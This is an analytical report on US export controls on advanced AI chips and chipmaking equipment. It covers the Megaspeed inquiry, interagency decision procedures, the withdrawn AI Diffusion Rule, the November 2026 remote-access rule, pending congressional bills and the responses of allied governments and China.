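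In this example the firm learns more when the official declines to answer, which happens in 70 of the 200 conversations. A rule follows in 50 of those 70, or about 71%. Something like this may have happened in 2022. When the October rule was released, ArentFox Schiff's lawyers wrote that they now understood why BIS's regulation writers had been so hard to reach for the previous two weeks. But they worked this out only afterwards, and a firm learns nothing from a refusal to comment if everyone in the office always refuses.

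Stated purposes are harder to check than predictions, because no later event proves them wrong. A firm that hears a rule is coming can see after six months whether it appeared. If an official privately says that a control "is really about" military use, or about trade talks, the listener has no comparable test. The official may be giving a personal view or the argument that worked best in one meeting.

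### The Megaspeed inquiry

Companies also contact officials, and in November 2026 one such contact became a public controversy. It concerned the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed, Nvidia's data-centre customer in Singapore.

On 9 November, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed current and former officials, that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had emailed BIS investigators to ask about the inquiry. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the account at length. Teter wrote that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact the investigators. They were alarmed that a company had invoked their superior's name, and some thought the contact might taint the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the email to August 2025 and adds that the investigators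 declined a meeting and forwarded the correspondence to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler had told the investigators to handle the case strictly by the book. According to the *Times*, the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work and took over.

A Commerce spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and had acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) reports that Commerce officials also denied that senior staff had interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. Megaspeed denied any illegal conduct and said it had hired outside lawyers to investigate.

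On 17 November the two departments published a joint statement dated the previous day. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed, and inspected the company in June with Singaporean officers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate public reporting, but they did not identify the errors or mention Teter's email.

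The two accounts agree on more than the tone of the statement suggests. In both, Commerce started the case and Justice took it over after the summer inspection. They differ on why the case moved, and the only public evidence is the word of unnamed officials for one account and an incomplete official chronology for the other. In the same statement, the departments praised Lutnick's leadership and compared their penalties favourably with those of the Biden administration, so they were also defending themselves.

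If the reported email is genuine, it illustrates the difficulty with private permission. A company believed, or at least wrote, that it had a senior official's approval, while the officials handling the case thought such approval was improper. The email does not show what Kessler said to Nvidia, whether he meant to help it, or whether the contact changed the outcome.

In October 2025 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Lutnick asking him to investigate Megaspeed, according to SWARK Today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). The Commerce Department had opened an investigation the year before and had already visited the company, but outsiders could see very little of this at the time. The department's public silence did not mean that it tolerated such sales.

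In November 2026, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. This followed reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of spying for China. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats are examining whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the US inquiry into suspected chip diversion. As of 1 December, Public Trust Tracker had found no public charges or court filings in the Megaspeed case.

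## Whose aims count when parts of the government disagree?

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay in restricting Megaspeed. He said on CNBC that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had favoured putting the company on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen", according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026). If he was right, the government's inaction reflected the wishes of one department, while four other agencies wanted the listing. Other rules and licence decisions may also reflect the views of only part of the government, so it helps to know who takes part in each kind of decision and who can block it.

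### Licences, listings and rules

The Commerce Department promotes American exports and also restricts some of them. The Defense Department mainly considers how a sale would help foreign militaries, the Energy Department considers nuclear weapons, and the State Department considers relations with other governments. Treasury has no regular say over export licences, but it runs financial sanctions, and its secretary, Scott Bessent, has led trade talks with China. The National Security Council (NSC) staff in the White House coordinate the departments, and the President can overrule any of them.

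An executive order that President Clinton issued in 1995 sets the procedure for deciding licences. Defense, State and Energy each have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, the application goes to a committee chaired by a Commerce official, who hears the others and then decides alone. A department that objects has five days to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official must sign the appeal. A committee of assistant secretaries then votes. A department that loses the vote can appeal to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the President.

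Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company, and Defense and State want to refuse. The Commerce chair can approve the sale anyway, and the licence is issued unless one of them appeals. An assistant secretary with many other disputes may choose not to. An approved licence is therefore good evidence of what Commerce wanted, but it shows only that the other departments did not object strongly enough to appeal.

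A different committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury, decides which organisations to add to the Entity List. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Any one member can therefore keep an organisation on the list when the others no longer want it there, which is one reason the list mostly grows.

This procedure makes Bessent's complaint puzzling. Three of the departments he named can sit on the committee, and together they could have outvoted Commerce and Energy. Perhaps none of them made a formal proposal, or perhaps Commerce, which chairs the committee, kept the matter from a vote. Bessent did not explain, saying people would have to ask Commerce about its "internal processes". The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) describes him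 as "frustrated" with the delay, but he was also defending his own department in a scandal.

Rules have no equivalent voting procedure. The 2018 Act requires the Commerce Secretary to consult State, Defense and Energy about what to control. In practice, NSC staff circulate drafts, the White House budget office reviews the important ones, and a cabinet secretary with access to the President can stop almost any rule. But only Commerce can amend the EAR, so its officials can also delay a rule by not acting.

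### A worldwide rule in a president's last week

Most of what was new in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 concerned countries other than China. Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS extended the requirement to the whole world and then divided the world into three tiers:

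- Eighteen close partners, among them Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Companies based there could go on buying with few limits.
- Most other countries, including Poland, India, Israel and Singapore. BIS capped each at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, which is about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the cap.
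- China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps if BIS approved them as trusted operators. To qualify for the broadest approval, a company had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the United States and the eighteen partner countries, and no more than 7% in any other single country. BIS also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished AI models.

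According to a trade law firm's summary, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS said it wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to give places that accepted security conditions access to American models and "the large clusters" of chips needed to train them. The caps partly served the first purpose, since smugglers can buy chips in a middle-tier country and send them on to China. But the risk of smuggling does not explain why a trusted American cloud company could have only 7% of its computing power in Poland. Officials evidently also wanted the largest AI data centres to be in the United States and a few allied countries. This applied the widest-lead aim to most of the world, with access to chips as the reward for accepting American conditions.

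The Biden administration left the decisive step, requiring compliance with the rule, to its successor. The main compliance date and the close of the comment period both fell on 15 May 2025, almost four months after Donald Trump took office, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Nvidia had publicly attacked the rule before BIS issued it, and foreign governments objected to being placed in the middle tier.

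On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened American companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, promoting deals for American AI chips in the Gulf. The new officials did not say that China should have more chips, and on the same day they issued the guidance against Huawei's Ascend processors.

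### What a company could believe for eighteen months

A published rule remains law until the agency amends it, so the May 2025 announcement amounted to a promise not to punish violations of a rule that was still formally in force. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a "lack of clarity" in the months before BIS removed the text, particularly about parts of the rule that had restated earlier BIS guidance. This mattered more to some companies than to others.

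A Polish cloud company that wanted 5,000 H200s in the summer of 2025 had little reason to worry about the licence requirement. The rule's text required a licence, but BIS had said publicly that it would not enforce the requirement, and Poland had needed no licence before the rule. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could in theory have sought them from the supplier, but it would have had to explain why the supplier should not have believed BIS.

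The legal position was much harder to judge for a supplier selling Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Since October 2023 BIS had required a licence for such a sale because the parent company was based in China. The AI Diffusion Rule then replaced that requirement with a worldwide one, which BIS declined to enforce. One lawyer could argue that no enforceable requirement remained. Another could reply that BIS had dropped only the rule's new requirements, and after January 2026 could add that, under its H200 rule, BIS still presumed it would deny licences for Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

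On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the requirement applied to any buyer whose ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials then disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap in the rule. Since even officials disagreed, a company could honestly have held either view. A careful company would have applied for a licence, though one that did not might have gained a large sale.

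A Malaysian data centre that rented chips to a Chinese AI company had the strongest case for believing it was acting lawfully. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. In May 2025 BIS warned that a licence might be needed if the provider knew a customer was training an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It did not change its position on ordinary commercial customers.

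According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a few parts of the AI Diffusion Rule when it finally withdrew it, including an exception for sending chips abroad for manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Trump administration thus rejected the rule's tiers but kept the legal reach that made them possible. In the preamble, BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced", which helps any company that relied on the earlier announcement.

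### Renting chips abroad

Export controls apply when goods, software or technology change hands or cross a border, and neither happens when a customer rents a chip over the internet. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 therefore restricts exports of the chips without regulating the rental itself. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power (more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries.

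An H200 scores 15,824, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3, so a data centre can provide up to 758 H200s to Chinese-headquartered customers without triggering the requirement. The number is smaller for newer chips because each one scores more.

DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s, totalled about 32 million TPP, 2.7 times the new limit. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or roughly two months on that cluster. The same run would take about five months on 758 H200s, or somewhat less if their faster links helped. A company willing to wait could therefore still train a model of late-2024 quality on rented chips without anyone needing a licence. The limit is, however, a serious obstacle to training the leading models of 2026, which take far more computing.

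Morrison Foerster notes several provisions that make the control harder to avoid. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning those networked to work as one. A data centre's owner or operator needs a licence if the centre starts serving Chinese customers after receiving its chips. The usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. But a Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. That would be of little use for training one large model, which needs thousands of chips constantly exchanging data, though it would work for answering users' questions.

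BIS wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from these countries to train advanced models. It did not distinguish between companies with and without military ties, which fits the aim of keeping the widest possible lead. It gave military and security reasons, including concerns about better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. As in October 2022, the target was a general capability and the justification was military use.

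Two features of the rule suggest that it does not aim for the widest possible lead. First, BIS will review rental applications case by case, so officials can approve as many as they like without changing the rule. By contrast, BIS presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to buy the same Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Second, BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is an obvious beneficiary. An official trying to hold back every Chinese technology company would not have made this exemption, and an official worried about diversion might not have either, because a data centre can run a recommender system and train a language model on the same chips.

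The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any customer in five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions against governments that tolerate evasion, although such restrictions have no obvious connection to chip licensing.

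Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the licence for these five countries, provided the exporter files reports. Microsoft could therefore equip a data centre near Kuala Lumpur while a Malaysian competitor waited for a licence. BIS can reasonably expect to supervise an American company more easily than a foreign one. The exception also gives American cloud companies an advantage in a fast-growing market, which fits the leadership purpose in the 2018 Act and a wish to have other countries use American providers. The first part of the rule still applies to them, so if Microsoft's data centre were to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, the supplier would need a licence for the chips.

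Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule is on weaker legal ground here. Morrison Foerster calls its assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". An operator accused of breaking the old rules could cite the advisory opinions, and Wiley says that before November 2026 US controls did not bar data centres from offering this kind of access. BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", wording that may have been meant to make the change look smaller than it was. The 90-day deadline is also awkward because the operator may already own the chips and have no further export to license. The threat of losing future supplies may therefore have more effect than the licence requirement itself.

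### Who wrote the rule, and why that week

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. Agencies almost never say that others wrote their rules. But in the published text, BIS wrote that the Department of Commerce was "establishing new rules" and listed two BIS officials as contacts for questions.

The simplest explanation is that the announcement was accurate, and Treasury and the NSC had taken over a rule that Commerce was slow to issue. But Commerce also had reasons to say so publicly. Bessent had accused it of delay three days earlier, and the announcement made him answerable for the result. It also let Commerce tell exporters and Beijing that Lutnick had not chosen this.

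Press reports before the release do not quite match the announcement. By late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had described a small group inside the administration working on the subject. About 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was finishing the rule, and noted that it could help the department answer its critics. Four days later, BIS's announcement credited two other bodies. Both accounts may be partly true, since officials from several departments often work on one draft, but people who heard that Commerce was behind the rule were misled about whose priorities it expressed.

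On 16 November, the day BIS released the rule and he left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping, President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments. According to Tang of the Associated Press, he suggested that Lutnick might have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." Trump may have been guessing, or protecting a friend. Still, it is unusual for a president to say that concern for a trade truce may have delayed a security measure, and to treat that as a respectable reason. His remarks are evidence for the bargaining aim, or at least for the view that officials weigh each restriction against relations with Beijing.

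Officials change sides as the subject and the political risk change, so a department's name is a poor guide to its aims. Treasury does not always favour strict controls, nor does Commerce always resist them. In July 2025 Bessent called the H20 restrictions a "negotiating chip". In November 2026 he wanted Megaspeed restricted and remote access closed, but he was content with direct sales of older chips. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC on 20 November, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had published the approvals of H200 sales to companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military.

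Bessent's position also leaves an odd combination of rules. Under the January rule, a Chinese company can apply to install H200s in its own data centre in China, where American officials cannot turn them off. Under the November rule, it faces a new barrier to renting the same chips in Malaysia, where they could be cut off within hours. Officials who worried only about the H200 would have had more reason to restrict the sale than the rental. The combination makes more sense if officials were thinking about Blackwell and later chips, which Chinese companies could rent abroad but not buy.

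Observers explained the timing differently:

- **The press** mostly pointed to the scandal. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the affair that had cost Jensen Huang his job. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described a department "rushing" to act, and noted that agencies often reserve interim final rules for emergencies.
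- **The House China committee** did not mention the scandal. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been using such loopholes "for years". He praised the rule both for keeping chips out of "ill-intentioned hands" and for protecting America's lead in AI.
- **Industry's lawyers** saw a long trend and a sudden push. Morrison Foerster described years of expanding controls "in fits and starts", and set the release against worldwide attention to smuggling and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. It added that companies had expected some of the changes but not others.

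BIS explained the rule by saying that advances in cloud computing had made remote access easier. That had been true for years, so it explains why officials wanted a rule but not why they issued it on 16 November.

The scandal probably determined when the rule came out, but had much less effect on its content. The rule is 132 pages long and was released four days after Huang's resignation, too soon for it to have been drafted in response. Bloomberg had reported as early as July 2025 that Commerce had drafted a rule to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, two of the five countries that BIS eventually named. For more than a year, officials who wanted to protect the trade truce, or American sales in South-East Asia, had been able to hold the rule back by not finishing it. After the scandal in November, the delay itself became grounds for criticism.

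The long wait is therefore at least as informative as the text. If the administration had put the widest possible lead first, it would have closed the route in 2025, when it already had a draft for two of the countries. If it had cared only about the truce, it probably would not have released the rule on the day Trump left to meet Xi. The aim that prevailed seems to have depended on which officials could delay a decision and which had to answer for the delay.

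### What Congress has proposed

Members of Congress had been trying to close the same route by law. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that controls on physical exports still let China "access our tech through the cloud". The House passed the bill by a large majority, but the Senate had not passed it. Tang lists other proposals before the Senate, none of which had become law by early December 2026.

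| Proposal | What it would do | Progress | What it suggests about its supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access bill | Let BIS control remote use of controlled technology | Passed the House | They think BIS lacked the power or the will to act |
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China | Pending | They do not trust the executive branch to decide alone |
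| Chip Security Act | Have companies track where AI chips go | Pending | They want to stop smuggling, and may accept legal sales |
| Equipment bill | Press the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Pending | They want to hold back Chinese fabs even where American firms have no sales to lose |

The remote access bill would still matter after the November rule. BIS's control depends on the export or transfer of a chip, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company renting chips that stay in Virginia. A law could cover the rental service directly and end arguments about the 2009 opinion. It would also be harder to undo than a rule. BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule with a press release, and a later administration could do the same to the remote access rule.

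The four proposals do not all have the same aim. A legislator concerned only about smuggling could vote for chip tracking and still welcome Nvidia selling more H200s to customers who pass the checks. Some supporters of tracking argue that it would make larger exports safe. The equipment bill goes much further, because it would hold back Chinese factories regardless of what their chips were for. One legislator can also hold two aims at once, as Moolenaar did when he gave the military-use aim and the widest-lead aim in consecutive phrases of his statement.

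Congressional review of licences is the proposal most clearly meant to stop presidents from bargaining with chip sales. A president who needs Congress's agreement to sell chips cannot offer them to Beijing in a private meeting, and has less to threaten with if withholding them requires a public argument. Supporters of review from both parties have complained that the Trump administration traded security for sales. But some of them were reacting to this President, and might care less about reviewing licences under another.

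Legislators also risk little by supporting bills that are unlikely to pass. They can show voters that they are tough on China and leave the executive branch to deal with angry companies and allied governments. Passage by one house is stronger evidence of intent, and enactment is stronger still, since members then have to accept the consequences. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both houses by then lapses. The usual way to save such a proposal is to attach it to the annual defence bill, as supporters of the GAIN AI Act tried and failed to do in 2025.

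## How do Beijing and allied governments read the controls?

The equipment bill before Congress puts pressure on allies as well as China, because Chinese fabs can buy much of what they need outside the United States, above all from ASML and Tokyo Electron. Korean and Taiwanese companies also run several of the most advanced fabs in China. Washington needs some restraint from Beijing too, since Chinese companies refine almost all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths, which American manufacturers use. So it matters what foreign governments think the controls are for. A Dutch minister can defend limits that keep chips out of Chinese weapons more easily than limits that keep American firms ahead. A Chinese official who expects Washington to tighten the controls whatever Beijing does has little reason to show restraint.

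### The understanding of January 2023

American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment in late January 2023 but did not publish it. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) wrote in February that Japan's trade ministry, METI, had made no official announcement. On 14 February a reporter asked the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, about the reported deal, noting that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chipmaking equipment, with 33% of sales (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). Without a published text, outsiders cannot compare what the Netherlands and Japan promised with what they later did.

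The Dutch government moved first. In March, trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced new controls in a *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures* (2023), without naming China. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced export controls on semiconductor manufacturing equipment* lists her three purposes: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to prevent long-term strategic dependence, and to maintain Dutch technological leadership. The second is nearly the reverse of the dependence aim, because she was worried about relying on others. The third resembles Sullivan's language about a lead, but refers to Dutch technology.

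European law affected how the Dutch minister Schreinemacher could justify the controls. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* finds that the first of her three purposes fits the Wassenaar Arrangement and the ordinary EU rules on dual-use goods, while the other two appear to rest on an article that lets member states act for "public security". A Dutch minister who privately wanted to hold back Chinese industry would have had to describe that goal in similar terms. When the rules were ready, Schreinemacher said the government had acted "on national security grounds", according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Dutch Government publishes additional semiconductor export measures*. The rules took effect on 1 September 2023.

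Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023. Nishimura said they were "not meant to target any one country" and denied coordinating them with Washington. The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*, which quotes him, also describes months of American lobbying and an agreement in principle. Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, a Japanese law firm, told clients that the United States had asked Japan and the Netherlands to act. The rules cover exports to every destination, but the procedure is easier for exports to friendly countries than to China. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* translates the final documents, which took effect on 23 July.

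| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | All outside the EU | All, with simpler procedures for friendly countries |
| Stated purpose | Limit China's military modernisation and human rights abuses | Prevent military and other undesirable use, avoid dependence, keep a Dutch lead | Prevent military diversion |
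| Usual treatment of Chinese-owned advanced fabs | Presumption of denial | Case by case | Review for the risk of military use |

Nishimura said Japan wanted to "prevent the military diversion of technologies", according to a report carried by Space War. But in a 2024 white paper, his own ministry, METI, wrote that US controls now targeted Chinese companies in general, and that US semiconductor policy had shifted "from securing relative superiority to absolute superiority". METI thus understood Washington to be seeking the widest possible lead, a broader aim than the one Japan gave for itself. Japan helped anyway, which suggests that a government can join the controls without sharing Washington's purpose, as long as it can justify its own part.

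### Servicing Dutch and Japanese machines

The allies tightened their rules further after 2023. In October 2023, BIS claimed control over shipments to advanced Chinese fabs of two ASML machine models that the Dutch rules did not cover. In September 2024, the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing, so ASML applied to The Hague instead of Washington. The Japanese consultant Hamamoto (2026) counts four rounds of tightening in Japan between July 2023 and February 2026.

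Neither ally matched the American ban on servicing, which had threatened the operation of machines Chinese fabs already owned. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service machines in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, including models their governments would no longer let them sell, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that Trump administration officials had pressed both governments to stop this servicing.

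CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025) found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule, but can generally control some advanced chips and equipment on their own authority. It concluded that differences with Washington also reflect how willing and able allies are to act.

Senators from both parties introduced the equipment bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in April 2026. It would give the Commerce and State departments 150 days, with one possible 90-day extension, to persuade each allied supplier country to adopt matching controls. If diplomacy failed, Commerce would have to impose American controls on that country's machines. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine that has American content or contains chips made with American tools. It would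 also have to refuse licences for servicing at the listed Chinese companies, which include SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC.

The senators cited military-civil fusion as a reason for the controls. But the bill's general test restricts a machine if Chinese companies cannot meet 75% of China's demand with tools that leading chipmakers elsewhere would be content to use. The test does not depend on any link to weapons, and it would restrict machines useful only for older chips if China could not make good versions of them. The bill also names all immersion lithography machines, which print finer patterns by passing light through water and which fabs use for many ordinary chips. The bill fits the aim of keeping the widest possible lead over China much better than it fits BIS's 2024 promise to spare commercial supply chains.

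Supporters of the MATCH Act also want equal treatment for American companies. The Vandenberg Coalition, which backs the bill, points out in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands. The primer overstates the contrast when it says Dutch and Japanese firms "do not have the same restrictions", since both countries control exports and American toolmakers have legally sold billions of dollars' worth of equipment to Chinese fabs. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* lists the uneven playing field for American producers among the problems the bill is meant to solve. Allied governments can easily see this goal as commercial.

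The loss of servicing might do less damage than supporters hope. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the machines to fail within a year without it, but also that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers in China, and those engineers could go to work for the fabs. Chinese suppliers can replace some parts and many etching and deposition tools. Lithography is the exception, and a complete ban there could stop advanced production for years.

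The Dutch government objects mainly to having Washington decide. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that he shared his allies' security concerns about uncontrolled exports of advanced chip technology (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026)). But he called the Dutch approach "surgical", aimed at proliferation and undesirable end use, and explained that EU law requires controls to be neutral between countries and to judge each application on its merits. A country-wide presumption of denial meets neither requirement. Money is also a concern. The member who questioned him noted that China had provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and that the company expected about 20% in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion.

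Dutch companies might also face Chinese penalties for obeying an American law. Sjoerdsma (2026) told parliament in June about a Chinese decree against foreign extraterritorial measures. Under it, Beijing plans to list foreign organisations that help carry out such measures. He declined to predict how Beijing would use the decree. That month he took his objections to Lutnick and members of Congress in Washington (van Gerven, 2026, *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*).

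The amendment text that the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June softened the American demands somewhat. It would make allies require licences for servicing at key Chinese fabs, but it applied the presumption of denial only to exports, so a Dutch government could have issued the servicing licences. Sjoerdsma's colleagues still opposed the bill. On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised a Politico report. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

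ChinaTalk compares the MATCH Act with President Reagan's attempt in 1982 to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. In the newsletter's view, the MATCH Act would provoke less anger, because Washington has negotiated over equipment for years and the allies mostly have commercial interests at stake. It advises readers to judge the bill by whether a maximum lead over China is critical to American security. The Dutch government has never accepted the need for such a lead as a premise for its own controls, so further American evidence about Chinese weapons may not change its mind.

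### Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China

Samsung makes NAND memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. Roughly 40% of Samsung's NAND and roughly 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM is made in China. In October 2022 BIS gave the three companies a year's permission to keep supplying these plants with restricted equipment. It later made the permission open-ended by naming the companies "validated end users", whose suppliers can ship approved items without a separate licence each time.

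These permissions let advanced production continue in China. They did not necessarily undermine the military-use aim, since Chinese companies could buy memory chips from Samsung wherever it made them. The permissions also kept Seoul's support and protected the world's memory supply. But the plants trained Chinese engineers and gave Chinese suppliers demanding customers, which mattered to officials who wanted the widest possible lead over China.

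In August 2025 BIS announced that the permissions would end on 31 December. It called them a loophole that disadvantaged American companies, and said it would license what the existing fabs needed to operate but not expansion or technical upgrades. *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026), a Korean news report, says that annual permits replaced the permissions in 2026 and that Samsung and SK Hynix were still waiting for their 2027 permits. BIS could now reconsider every year what had been a lasting promise to allies. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) found that both companies nevertheless planned to spend more on upgrading their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, so they either expected permission or wanted to install equipment while they could.

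SK Hynix's Dalian plant forced American officials to choose between limiting production in China and attracting it to the United States. The company wanted licences to expand Dalian, arguing that the income would help pay for new memory plants in New York. AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in November that American officials had held up the equipment. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) puts the possible investment at $45 billion. According to 권, Reuters reported on 4 December that SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, had dropped the plan, although Solidigm says only that nothing is settled. If Reuters is right, officials lost a large American investment by limiting a friendly company's plant in China. They may not have chosen this deliberately, because taking too long over an application can have the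 same result.

Congress has been gentler on this point. The Senate's MATCH Act, which puts the most pressure on the Dutch and Japanese, exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China from its country-wide controls. Korean fabs there would therefore remain under the annual permits.

### Containment, in Beijing's reading

Chinese officials have described the controls as containment from the beginning. In December 2022 China complained to the World Trade Organization about the October rule, and in March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". In an April 2024 call, he told Biden that China would not sit by if Washington insisted on holding back China's advanced industries. American commentary supported this reading. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the Associated Press that the United States had committed itself to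 telling China "you will not achieve your number one goal" (Boak, 2022, *China 'crystal clear' it will use computer chips 'to harm us'*).

Boak also presents Xi's pledge of faster progress towards self-reliance, at the Communist Party congress in October 2022, as a response to the controls. It was at most partly that, since BIS had issued them nine days before the congress opened and self-reliance was already policy. The timing of China's mineral controls is much better evidence of retaliation:

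- **July 2023.** Beijing announced licensing for gallium and germanium, used in chips and optics, three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rules.
- **October 2023.** It announced controls on graphite, used in batteries, three days after BIS tightened the chip rules.
- **December 2024.** It banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States one day after the BIS equipment package.
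- **October 2025.** It announced sweeping controls on rare earths ten days after a new BIS rule on the affiliates of listed companies.

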